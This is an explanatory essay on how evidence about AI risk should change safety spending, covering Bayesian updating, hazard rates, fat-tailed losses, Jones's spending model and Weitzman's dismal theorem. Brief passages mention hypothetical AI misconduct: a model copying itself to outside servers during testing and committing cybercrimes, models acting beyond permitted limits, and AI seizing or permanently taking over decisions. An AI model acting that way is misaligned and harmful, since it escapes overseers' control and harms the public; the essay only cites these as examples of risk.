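# How Evidence About AI Risk Should Change Spending on Safety

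## The decision and the arithmetic of updating

Safety investment in artificial intelligence (AI) is anything that a person or organisation gives up to lower the chance or size of harm from AI systems, whether money, computing power, staff time, or time lost to delay. Nobody yet knows how dangerous advanced AI will be, so the people who build, regulate and fund it must guess when they decide how much precaution to take. They decide again when a new model turns out stronger than they expected, a test goes badly, or a system does damage. How far such news should change their decision depends on both probability theory, which determines how evidence changes a belief, and economics, which connects the belief to a budget.

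### Who decides, and what they can buy

A developer's main decision is how to divide its computing power. The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that splits its chips among paying customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. Safety research covers alignment (making models pursue the goals their developers intend), interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model) and testing. In his scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. A developer can also hold back a release and buy security, which protects against theft of the model and against the model acting outside its permitted limits.

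A government mostly decides how other people's resources are used. It can order a pause, cap the risk a company may run, or set minimum shares of computing power for particular uses. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives the example of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. A funder, such as a foundation, can pay for research and testing that companies neglect, but it cannot make anyone slow down.

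Gan points out that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research, meaning how much danger a month of it removes. Without that measurement, nobody knows how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk.

The choice recurs because information arrives gradually, and because earlier choices affect which information arrives. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes learning by doing, where only building or using a technology reveals its effects, from learning by waiting, where time and research reveal them without any increase in use. The paper assumes that expansion can't be reversed, so a developer that holds back this year can still choose whether to expand next year. Economists call the value of keeping that choice an option value. Deciding how much to spend given a belief is a separate problem from forming the belief, which comes first.

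### Hazard and exposure

The hazard of an event is the chance per unit of time that it happens, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, but probabilities do so only approximately. If the hazards over a period sum to H, the probability of at least one event in the period is 1 − e^(−H). In Gan's illustration, a hazard of 0.01 a month for a year sums to 0.12, which gives a probability of about 11 percent.

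The same formula helps interpret some current proposals. The AI Futures Project suggests, as an example, a ceiling of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. A company that stayed at that ceiling for 18 months would accumulate a hazard of 0.18, which gives a probability of catastrophe of about 16 percent. In the group's example of 18 months without regulation, the probability is 75 percent, which corresponds to a summed hazard of 1.39, or nearly 8 percent a month on average. These figures are judgements, and Gan uses them as such. No one has estimated them from data.

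A hazard can change over time. In Gan's model, it rises as systems become more capable and falls as safety knowledge accumulates. He also separates the danger from a deployed model, which grows with every month of use, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capability advances. During a pause in development, the danger from training stops, but the danger from models already in use continues.

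A count of incidents means little without a measure of exposure, which is the amount of use, or of time in use, over which incidents could have occurred. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that business spending on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, grew by more than 300 percent in 2025. If use grew in proportion to spending, exposure at least quadrupled, and a doubling of incidents over the same year would mean that incidents per unit of use had at least halved. People who live among these systems may still care more about the total number of incidents than about the rate.

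### Bayes' rule

The probabilities in all this are degrees of belief, or credences, in the sense of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*: they express how strongly somebody holds a claim, and they ought to change with the evidence. The belief before a piece of evidence is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. Bayes' rule connects the two, most conveniently in odds:

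posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose a regulator believes that AI causes a serious incident either once in five years on average (a hazard of 0.2 a year) or once in fifty years (0.02 a year). The regulator gives the higher rate a probability of 20 percent, which is odds of 1 to 4. Five years then pass without an incident. The probability of this is e^(−1), or 0.37, at the higher rate and e^(−0.1), or 0.90, at the lower. The Bayes factor is 0.37/0.90, about 0.41, so the regulator's probability for the higher rate falls from 20 percent to 9 percent. If exactly one incident had occurred, the factor would have been about 4.1 and the probability would have risen to 50 percent.

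The factor depends on the rival hypothesis as much as on the evidence. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) works through Laplace's problem of how sure an observer can be that the sun will always rise after seeing it rise n times. The Bayes factor in favour of "always" is n + 1 if the alternative is that the sun's chance of rising could be anything from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. Five sunrises therefore give a factor of six, compared with about two and a half for five quiet years in the regulator's case. The sun's factor is larger because the first sunrise had only a 50% chance of happening under the alternative. Few people expect a serious AI incident every other year, so a quiet year should change their beliefs less.

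### An unknown rate of incidents

A real decision-maker considers more than two possible rates. The Gamma distribution is a common way to spread belief over all of them. Its two parameters behave like a count of incidents and an amount of exposure. Gamma(0.5, 10 years) is roughly the belief of somebody who has watched for ten years and seen half an incident. Its mean is 0.5/10, or 0.05 serious incidents a year.

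Updating the prior takes only addition. The prior density at a rate r is proportional to r^(−0.5) × e^(−10r). If incidents arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of k incidents in t years is proportional to r^k × e^(−rt). Multiplying the two expressions adds k to the exponent of r and t to the 10, so the posterior is also a Gamma distribution, with parameters 0.5 + k and 10 + t. Five years without an incident lower the mean by a third, from 0.05 to 0.5/15, or 0.033. One incident in those five years would instead double the mean to 1.5/15, or 0.10.

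Another person could start from the same mean and barely change their estimate. Gamma(5, 100 years) also has a mean of 0.05, but five years without an incident lower it only to 0.048, and one incident in those five years raises it only to 0.057. A decision-maker who reports just "5 percent a year" therefore leaves out something just as important as the mean, which is how much experience the estimate is based on.

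The assumption of a constant rate is weak when the technology changes quickly. Trout and colleagues warn that insurers' statistical models will lag behind AI, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can finish unaided doubles about every four months. A year without incidents from weak systems is therefore poor evidence about strong ones and should count as less than a full year of exposure.

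### The size of harm and its frequency

The frequency and severity of incidents can change independently. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that some precautions affect only the probability of an accident and others only its severity. Its examples for AI range from a consumer who follows faulty advice to a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. According to Trout and colleagues, incidents relative to use currently appear to be falling, while the worst incidents appear to be getting worse, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death cases in 2025. The evidence for both trends is thin, and a lawsuit is a rough measure of harm, but it is quite possible for average safety to improve while the worst incidents become more severe.

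The standard description of severe extremes is the Pareto law. Let X be the size of a loss in multiples of some threshold, so that the smallest loss in the count has size 1. Then, in the form that *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives,

P(X > x) = x^(−a), for x of at least 1.

The number a is the tail exponent, and a smaller a means more frequent extremes. With a = 2, one loss in a hundred exceeds ten times the threshold and one in ten thousand exceeds a hundred times. A distribution has a fat tail when the probability of extreme values falls as a power of their size, as it does here. If an exponential distribution, which has a thin tail, is fitted so that one loss in a hundred also exceeds ten times the threshold, only one in 10^22 exceeds a hundred times.

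When losses have a fat tail, the worst loss so far is a bad guide to the size of the next record loss. *Pareto models for risk management* (2019) gives the average of all losses above a level x as x × a/(a − 1), where a is the tail index and exceeds 1. With a = 2, losses that break a record of 50 will average 100. If a is 1 or less, the average loss is infinite, as *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) explains. Actual losses are finite, and Conte and Kelly (2021), in *Understanding the Improbable*, a survey of fat tails in environmental economics, interpret an infinite estimate as a sign that the data contain few or no cases near the true upper limit. They also show that choosing the wrong distribution can understate the chance of large losses. The normal curve that best fits damage from American hurricanes implies that one storm in a hundred does more than $31.1 billion of damage,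 but three of the last 71 storms in their data did.

A fat tail in the size of harm differs from wide uncertainty about how often harm occurs. The Gamma(0.5, 10 years) belief is very uncertain, and its middle 90 percent runs from about one incident in 5,000 years to about one in 5 years. Yet its tail is thin, because the probability of ever higher rates falls exponentially. Conte and Kelly make a similar point about climate research, where a high upper estimate may come from a fat tail or from a thin tail with a large variance, and readers often cannot tell which from published summaries.

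Each quiet year narrows the belief about how frequent losses are but provides no information about how large the next one would be. Even an incident provides little information about size. The usual estimate of a from a single loss is 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the loss, measured in thresholds. A loss of twice the threshold gives a = 1.44 and an average loss of a little over three thresholds, while a loss of three times the threshold gives a = 0.91 and an infinite average. Such an estimate is too unreliable to set a budget on, but with catastrophes there may be only one observation.

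### Why a foreseeable rise in worry belongs in today's belief

Bayes' rule also restricts what people may expect of their own future beliefs. The probability that somebody gives to a claim today must equal the average of the probabilities they expect to give it later, each weighted by its chance. The Gamma example obeys the rule. Before the five years begin, the possible outcomes look like this:

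| Incidents in five years | Probability today | Mean rate afterwards | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.816 | 0.033 | 0.027 |
| One | 0.136 | 0.100 | 0.014 |
| Two or more | 0.047 | 0.194 (average) | 0.009 |

The products add up to 0.05, the starting mean. The estimate will probably fall a little but may rise a lot, and the two possibilities balance. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the general rule that a small chance of strong evidence in one direction is balanced by a large chance of weak evidence in the other.

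Suppose a developer's staff put the probability of a catastrophe before 2035 at 10 percent. They think next year's model is 80 percent likely to pass some alarming test. They say they will raise their estimate to 40 percent if it passes and lower it to 5 percent if it doesn't. The weighted average of those later estimates is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or 33 percent. Their current estimate of 10 percent is therefore inconsistent with their own forecasts, and they gain nothing by waiting for the test result before correcting it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applies the same reasoning to people who expect to grow more worried as AI improves.

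The rule applies to a fixed claim, such as that a catastrophe will happen before a given date. The monthly hazard can still climb foreseeably as systems become stronger, provided that today's belief about the whole period already includes the climb. A single piece of evidence can also point the wrong way. In an example from *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Alice gives a 10 percent probability to a die being loaded so that it shows a five one time in five. Even if it is loaded, the first throw will show another number four times in five, which would lower her belief to 9.6 percent. A five would raise it to 11.8 percent. Averaged over the possible first throws of a loaded die, her belief rises very slightly, to 10.06 percent. But Alice does not know whether the die is loaded, and when she averages over both possibilities using her current probabilities, her expected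 belief is exactly 10 percent.

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin 2019) turns the rule into a test that an outsider can run. A consistent person can go from 5 percent to certainty only 5 percent of the time. If p is the starting belief, expressed as a fraction, the squared changes in belief should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the truth is known. For a starting belief of 10 percent, that is 0.09. A committee that swings from 10 percent to 40 and back, twice, has already moved by 0.36, four times the expected amount. The chance that a consistent committee would move that much is at most one in four. When Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters of geopolitical events, they found about 20 percent more movement than expected on average, so people who follow the news closely do tend to revise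 their beliefs too much.

### Three answers

The arithmetic doesn't determine how much to spend on safety or when. One answer is to spend heavily as insurance before the danger is clear, because the worst cases may account for most of the expected harm. Another is to go slowly where time and research will reveal the danger, and to expand use in careful steps where only use will reveal it. The third is to write down now which findings will lead to which restrictions.

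## How much to spend at a given level of belief

To turn a belief about danger into a budget, a decision-maker needs two more numbers: the size of the loss, and the amount of danger that a given amount of spending removes. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody spends anything to prevent it, D the loss it would cause, and s the safety investment. Suppose that each extra unit of spending removes the same proportion of whatever danger remains, so that spending s lowers the probability from p to p × e^(−ks). The number k is the safety productivity. What the decision-maker pays, plus what they still expect to lose, is then

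s + pD × e^(−ks).

### A simple spending rule

One more unit of spending costs 1 and lowers the expected loss by kpD × e^(−ks). That saving shrinks as s grows, so it makes sense to keep spending until the saving has fallen to 1. This happens when e^(ks) = kpD, and the best amount is therefore

s = ln(kpD)/k.

If kpD is below 1, even the first unit costs more than it saves, and the best amount is zero.

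This example measures losses and spending as percentages of one year's income. If the catastrophe would cause a loss equivalent to 120 years' consumption, and consumption roughly equals income, D is 12,000. If k is 0.2, spending 1 percent of a year's income removes about 18 percent of the remaining danger. At p = 1 percent, kpD is 24 and the rule gives spending of 15.9 percent of a year's income. Below p = 0.042 percent, it gives zero. These inputs are illustrative. The 120-year figure has some basis in how governments value lives, but the value of k is invented.

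Spending rises with the logarithm of the believed risk, p. Doubling p adds 3.5 percentage points to the budget, whether p goes from 1 to 2 percent or from 10 to 20. This is because spending under the rule always reduces the danger to the same level, 1/(kD), or 0.042 percent here, so a danger twice as large only has to be halved one more time. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent should spend 27.4 percent of a year's income, which is less than twice the budget of someone who puts it at 1 percent. When p is small, evidence with a Bayes factor of B multiplies p by nearly B and so changes the budget by about ln(B)/k, which is 3.5 points for a factor of 2 and 11.5 for a factor of 10.

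Evidence about k can matter as much as evidence about p, and its effect is harder to guess:

| Safety productivity k | Best spending at p = 1% | Best spending at p = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| 0.2 | 15.9 | 19.4 |
| 0.1 | 24.8 | 31.8 |
| 0.02 | 43.8 | 78.4 |
| 0.01 | 18.2 | 87.5 |
| 0.005 | 0 | 36.5 |

If safety work turns out to be half as productive as people thought (k = 0.1 instead of 0.2), the budget at p = 1 percent rises by 9 points, more than twice the effect of doubling p. The increase comes from needing more work to reach the same level of safety. If productivity keeps falling, spending peaks at about 44 percent and then drops to nothing, because the work no longer pays for itself. A disappointing result from safety research can therefore be a reason to spend more or to stop, depending on the previous value of k. The largest entries in the table aren't realistic, since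 the rule treats losing the last tenth of a person's income as no worse than losing the first.

If a decision-maker chooses only once and knows D and k, only the average of their belief about p matters, because the expected loss is proportional to p. A regulator who is sure that the risk is 1 percent should spend as much as one who thinks there is a 90 percent chance of no risk and a 10 percent chance of a 10 percent risk. The shape of the belief does matter when the decision-maker can choose again later, because the second regulator has far more to learn. It also matters if D has no finite average, which is the starting point of the case for early insurance, or if k is unknown, which complicates any rule fixed in advance.

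### Jones's model

The best-known attempt to put real figures into such a calculation is Jones (2025), *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* It starts from the value that American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP) per person of about $85,000. Because the $100,000 covers the whole of a remaining life, Jones spreads it over the ten or twenty years in which the catastrophe might happen. The result is 5 to 10 percent of income a year, before accounting for how well the spending works. For comparison, the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in lost activity during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent, though Jones does not claim that this was the right amount.

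In the full model, one representative person divides income between consumption and safety for a period of T years, at the end of which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The probability after spending x is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ × e^(−αNx).

Here δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of it that spending can remove, and N is the number of people who each spend x. Jones sets α through a more intuitive number, ξ, the share of the removable risk that spending a year's entire GDP would eliminate. Unlike in the simple rule, some of the risk remains however much people spend, and each further cut in consumption hurts more than the one before. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ and ξ are both one half, and T is ten years. Spending a year's entire GDP would then lower the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent, as Jones explains in slides from August 2025.

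The condition for spending nothing resembles kpD < 1. It is, approximately,

ξT × WTP < 1,

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, in years of income. A typical American of 40 has about forty years left to live. By the end of the ten-year period, thirty remain, and after discounting, Jones values them at roughly 120 years' consumption. Half of a 1 percent risk is therefore worth 0.6 years' income. The left side of the condition is 5 × 0.6, or 3, and so the model recommends spending. If φ or ξ were a fifth as large, the left side would be 0.6, and if the initial risk were 0.1 percent it would be 0.3. In all three cases the best amount is zero.

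At the baseline values, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP a year, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. This is close to the simple rule's 15.9 percent above only by coincidence, since that was a single payment and its k was nearly thirty times as productive. The best share is 8.3 percent with half the baseline risk and 23.2 percent with twice the baseline risk. It is lower both when safety spending is less effective (7.2 percent at ξ = 0.2) and when it is more effective (12.5 percent at ξ = 0.8), the same rise and fall as in the table above.

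These figures exclude everyone not yet born. If the person also cares about one future generation as large as the present one, the share rises to 29.5 percent. Shulman and Thornley also argue, in a volume on longtermism, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more spending against catastrophes. Longtermism is the view that the far future should weigh heavily in today's decisions. Shulman and Thornley add that democratic governments couldn't follow the longtermist argument, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today.

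Since nobody knows the inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from a range. The ranges were almost the whole interval from 0 to 1 for both φ and ξ, $5 million to $15 million for the value of a life, and 5 to 20 years for the length of the period.

| | Risk 0–2% | Risk 0–2%, one future generation counts | Risk 0–10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean share of GDP | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
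| Runs with zero spending | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs with 1% of GDP or more | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Widening the range of risk from 0–2 percent to 0–10 percent multiplies the average risk by five, but the mean share spent rises only by a factor of about two and a half. The fraction of runs with no spending falls from a third to an eighth. In those remaining runs, either the risk is very small or spending barely reduces it.

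The mean of 8.1 percent is an average over 10 million runs, each of which finds the best budget for someone who knows the true inputs, including whether safety work is any use. A real government doesn't know these inputs and has to choose one budget for all the cases, so its best budget may not be 8.1 percent. Jones does not insist on a precise figure. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, quotes him as saying that "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". Jones puts the minimum at 1 percent of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year.

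### A problem with the baseline

The baseline result doesn't fit the valuation behind it. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about 0.4 years' consumption if a life is worth 120 years' consumption. The representative person is therefore paying about four times what the reduction is worth. According to Jones, even removing all the removable risk is worth only 0.6 years' consumption.

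The ten-year period is the likely cause. The equation for the best amount includes the benefit of ten years of spending, through the factor T, but the cost of only one year. The simple rule measures both in the same unit and gives a different answer with the same inputs. If spending a year's income removes half of the removable risk, k is 0.0069. With a removable risk of 0.5 percent, kpD is then 0.42, which is below 1, so the best amount under this rule is zero.

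Counting the sacrifice in all ten years has the same effect on Jones's equation as dividing the risk by ten. Spending then becomes worthwhile at an initial risk of about 2.4 percent. The 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones gives for a risk of 0.5 percent instead applies to a risk of 5 percent, and the baseline's 15.8 percent applies to a risk of 10 percent. The simulated spending shares would also fall, and more runs would result in no spending.

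Large budgets are still justified after this correction, but only if the risk is at least several percent or safety work is more productive than Jones assumes. In the survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. His claim that a 1 percent risk is enough to justify very large spending is much less well supported.

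### Doubts about the inputs

If the right amount to spend depends on whether the risk is 1 percent or 5 percent, the quality of the surveys matters. In conference slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, praises the paper for taking on a hard question but doubts several of its inputs. Lashkari lists reasons experts' answers may be biased, including overconfidence and question wording, and quotes two critics of the survey. One, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, objects that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already expect disaster.

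Because the budget depends on the logarithm of the risk estimate, this dispute matters less for anyone whose estimate is well above the threshold. In the illustration with k = 0.2, cutting a survey estimate from 10 percent to 5 lowers the budget by only 3.5 points. Near the threshold, halving the estimate can reduce the budget to zero, and with Jones's lower safety productivity, the threshold is close to the disputed estimates.

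Lashkari also questions how much the spending would achieve. Jones begins with a rough calculation in which 1 percent more spending lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its level. Lashkari shows that this implies a budget of about $1,000 a person, whereas the baseline implies nearly $14,000. Both calculations use practically the same risk and value of a life, so almost all of the difference comes from an assumption about effectiveness for which neither has data. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thread *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten) worries that spending $100 billion a year could make matters worse. The worry has some basis, since people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of increasing it. Jones's simulations exclude this possibility because ξ is never negative.

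It is also unclear what counts as safety spending. Lashkari argues that the parallel with Covid is loose because the pandemic's deaths and the costs of fighting it were both fairly clear, while it is less clear what people would be paying for with AI. Most proposals for reducing the risk would also change how fast AI develops, so a planner can't choose a safety budget and a pace of development separately. Lashkari puts AI investment at the time at about 1 percent of American GDP. A safety budget of 15.8 percent would have been many times larger, and it is hard to see how researchers could have used that much money. A pause, by contrast, could cost that much in lost output without any direct spending.

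Lashkari suggests that people may also dislike not knowing the probability, apart from the danger itself. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. In its strictest form, the decision-maker considers every probability that seems plausible and picks the budget that does best under the worst of them, so only the top of the range matters. With the illustrative inputs, a person who finds anything from 0 to 2 percent plausible would act on 2 percent instead of the average of 1 percent, and would spend 19.4 percent of a year's income instead of 15.9. That increase is modest for such a cautious attitude, but it grows if the person has no idea where the plausible range ends.

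A decision-maker must also choose whose income and whose losses to count. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's conclusion but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending, and considers national governments as one possibility. Suppose that in the simple rule, k = 0.2 is the effect of spending 1 percent of the world's income. For a country with 4 percent of that income, spending 1 percent of its own income gives a k of only 0.008. At a 1 percent risk, its kpD is 0.96, so it would spend nothing if it acted alone and counted only its own citizens.

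### Willingness to pay to avoid extinction

Other economists have asked what safety would be worth if people could buy it. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) imagine AI that does all economically valuable work better than people and permanently takes over the most important decisions. The economy grows by as much as 30 percent a year if the AI's goals fit human welfare, and humanity dies out if they don't. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people would give up, every year forever, to be certain of the good outcome.

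With a discount rate of 3 percent and growth of 30 percent, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. They would give up 92 percent to avoid certain extinction after 100 years, and 25 percent to avoid a 1 percent chance of immediate extinction followed by a 1 percent chance of extinction fifty years later. Growiec and Prettner consider these estimates low because the estimates are based on the assumption that people always gain a good deal from becoming richer. They prefer to assume that the benefit of extra wealth levels off, in which case people would give up almost everything.

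These shares are far larger than Jones's, but the comparison is misleading for two reasons. First, the payments come out of an economy that grows extremely fast, so somebody who gave up 87.5 percent of consumption would return to today's standard of living in about seven years and keep getting richer. Second, the payment removes the danger completely, so the calculation leaves out safety productivity. In the simple rule, the corresponding quantity is pD, the value of removing the whole risk. At p = 1 percent, it is 120 percent of a year's income, while the best spending is 15.9 percent with a k of 0.2 and nothing with a k of 0.005. Willingness to pay is therefore an upper limit on the budget, and a high limit alone can't show that the world spends too little, although Growiec and Prettner draw that conclusion.

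They also calculate the largest risk worth accepting in exchange for faster growth. If the benefit of extra wealth levels off in the way they consider realistic, the limit is a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. This result depends heavily on how far people today are from bare subsistence, the point at which life in the model has no value. The published figures correspond to consumption of about 47,000 times that level, as though a person could live on a dollar a year. People that far above subsistence have almost nothing to gain from growth, so they accept almost no risk for it. If subsistence were a hundredth of today's consumption, the same formula would give a limit of about 6 percent. The same change would reduce the willingness to pay to avoid a 10 percent risk only from 87.5 to 77 percent.

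## The case for insuring early against the worst cases

The case for insuring early starts from doubt that anyone can estimate the average loss, which the spending rule requires. If rare disasters account for most of the expected harm, experience of ordinary harm is a poor guide to how much to spend. Decision-makers who wait for clear evidence may not get it until a disaster happens.

A low probability is no reason to go without insurance. Quiggin (2018), in *why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, points out that climate scientists call an outcome "extremely unlikely" if its chance is 5 percent or less. Most events people insure against, such as a car crash or death in a given year, are that unlikely. But nobody outside humanity could pay compensation after a global catastrophe, so insurance here means spending now to make one less likely or less severe.

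### The dismal theorem

The theory comes from climate economics. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) proved what he called the dismal theorem, which concerns the value of an extra unit of consumption in a future that might be disastrous.

Let C be future consumption, net of any damage, as a multiple of today's, and let Y = ln C be its growth. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poor people than to rich ones. In the usual formula its value is C^(−η), or e^(−ηY), where η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, a common choice, someone whose consumption halves values an extra unit four times as much. Before any discount for time, the average of e^(−ηY) over all possible futures is what people would pay today for one guaranteed extra unit later.

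Suppose first that Y follows a normal curve whose mean μ and standard deviation s are both known. The average is then e^(−ημ + η²s²/2), which is finite. Much of the economics of risk relies on formulas like this one.

Now suppose that an observer doesn't know s and has to infer it from n past observations and a prior belief proportional to s^(−k), where a larger k means less belief in large values of s. Weitzman chooses this form because it makes the conclusions independent of the units of measurement. To predict Y, the observer averages the normal curves for every possible s, weighting each by its posterior probability. The result is a Student-t distribution, which is almost the same as a normal curve near the middle. Far from the mean, its density falls only in proportion to 1/|Y|^(n+k), so it has a fat tail.

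The last step multiplies the value of an extra unit at each level of Y by the probability of that level. As Y falls, the value grows exponentially and the probability shrinks only as a power, so the value eventually outgrows it. The average is therefore infinite for any finite amount of data. With η = 2, n + k = 20 and a modest spread in the data, the product shrinks until consumption is about 1/22,000 of its expected level, then grows without limit. With n + k = 40, the turning point is at about 1/500,000,000 of the expected level, and more data push it further out without removing it.

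Weitzman extends the result to almost any distribution whose scale is unknown, including distributions that would have a definite worst case if the scale were known. He does not take the infinity literally, and he adds a floor on consumption, below which people would die. In his final theorem, for any given amount of data, the price of a guaranteed future unit of consumption rises without limit as this floor approaches zero. If the floor is fixed instead, enough data bring the price to its true value.

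### What the theorem assumes and leaves out

The proof requires that the value of an extra unit of consumption grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. It also requires a prior that gives enough weight to large values of s. Weitzman acknowledges that a prior whose tail falls faster than any power would make the average finite, though the average would then depend heavily on the prior. Finally, the proof assumes that nobody has independent knowledge that the damage has a limit.

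Even with these assumptions, the theorem doesn't determine how much to spend. Nordhaus (2010) observes in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* that the theorem contains no policy. Extreme outcomes can dominate the expected loss without affecting the best policy. If nobody could deflect the largest asteroids, for example, their size would be irrelevant to the budget for asteroid defence.

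The price in the theorem is also for a guaranteed unit of future consumption, which no real precaution delivers. Conte and Kelly describe a model by Millner (2013) in which cutting emissions makes the tail thinner. Small cuts are enough if they thin the tail effectively, even though the first unit of protection has infinite value, but people would pay everything they have if cuts thin it too little. So the result depends on how productive safety work is in the worst cases, which may differ from how productive it is in ordinary ones. For example, training a chatbot to give better medical advice may do nothing to prevent an AI system from seizing control.

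### What a cap on losses does

A cap makes any average loss finite, because every loss above the cap is counted as equal to the cap. Under the same Pareto law, with a cap of M times the threshold, the average loss in multiples of the threshold is 1 + ln M if the tail exponent is 1, and 2√M − 1 if it is 0.5.

| Tail exponent | Average loss, cap of one million | Average loss, cap of one billion |
|---|---|---|
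| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| 0.5 | 1,999 | about 63,000 |

With an exponent of 2, the cap makes no practical difference. With an exponent of 1, raising it a thousandfold increases the average by about half. With an exponent of 0.5, the same change multiplies the average by 32, so the average depends mainly on the cap. Half of it comes from losses that reach the cap, although only one loss in 1,000 reaches the lower cap and one in 32,000 reaches the higher.

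The effect on a budget is smaller, because the simple spending rule uses the logarithm of the loss. If k is 0.2 and precaution reduces all losses in the same proportion, raising the cap from a million to a billion adds about 2 percent of a year's income to the budget when the exponent is 1, and 17 percent when the exponent is 0.5.

Weitzman's floor on consumption works in the same way. He links it to the value of a life, which he puts at roughly a hundred times a person's annual consumption. With η = 2, this sets the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption, and people would give up about 33 percent of their consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends life. He thinks the value for civilisation as a whole is presumably much higher, and tries a thousand, which lowers the floor to 0.1 percent and raises the amount people would give up to about 83 percent. Conte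 and Kelly report an even wider range from a climate model by Newbold and Daigneault. Preventing all warming is worth 10 percent of consumption a year with a floor of 0.5 percent of current consumption, and 99 percent with a floor of one ten-millionth.

### When tails matter

Nordhaus accepts that extreme events can dominate a decision but doubts that they often do. He imagines a planner who must decide how close to a fault line people may build. The planner first considers only earthquakes that happen at least once a century, then adds the thousand-year earthquake, then the ten-thousand-year one. If the safe distance eventually stops changing much, the planner has an answer, even if rare earthquakes changed it a good deal along the way. If the distance goes from 200 metres to 400 to 1,000 and keeps growing, no best answer exists. Only this last case resembles the dismal theorem, and it requires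 either a very fat tail or very strong aversion to risk, though less aversion is needed when the tail is fatter.

To test whether history contains such a tail, Nordhaus examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15 percent, he estimated a tail exponent of 4.2. He argues that even with an exponent of 3, the result would be infinite only if risk aversion were at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

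The margin looks narrower than that. His condition uses the exponent of the probability density, but he estimates the exponent of the tail probability, which is higher by one. With an estimated exponent of 3, a risk aversion of 3 would be enough. For falls of more than 70 percent, his estimate is only 2.4, give or take 0.75, which is close to the usual risk aversion of 2. That estimate is weak because the most extreme observations all come from Liberia. Wars and collapses in single countries are also a doubtful guide to a global disaster, because the rest of the world survived them and could help to repair the damage.

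Nordhaus also rejects the assumption about near-zero consumption, because it implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^20. He suggests treating the loss of all consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, much as health economists put a finite value on preventing a death.

Millner turns this suggestion into a formula by adding a constant b to consumption before calculating its value. With η = 2 and b equal to a tenth of today's consumption, an extra unit of consumption is worth 121 times as much to someone who consumes nothing as to someone at today's level. With b equal to a hundredth, it is worth about 10,000 times as much. Conte and Kelly report that Millner's results change little once b is above 1 in his model's units. Some behavioral studies estimate b at well above 1, but others estimate negative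 values, which this result does not cover.

Robert Pindyck, another economist, instead directly limits how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. According to Conte and Kelly, he finds examples in which people would pay more to escape a thin-tailed risk than a fat-tailed one. This can happen because a thin-tailed distribution can still make moderately severe disasters quite likely. So knowing that a tail is fat is not enough to justify a larger budget.

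*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman 2009), a reply to an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections, concedes that anyone can remove the infinity. Weitzman objects that this leaves a very large number whose size depends on obscure choices about the cap, the floor or the prior. He also argues that uncertainty about the shape of the tail should favour caution. If one expert says a house needs fire insurance and an equally credible expert says it doesn't, the owner shouldn't toss a coin, because the two possible mistakes have very different costs.

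The table above illustrates his point. Someone who assigns a 90 percent probability to an exponent of 2 and 10 percent to an exponent of 0.5, with a cap of one million, should expect an average loss of about 202, a hundred times what the more probable view implies. This is a good argument for more precaution than the most likely model justifies, but it doesn't establish how much more, since the same beliefs give an average of about 6,300 with the higher cap.

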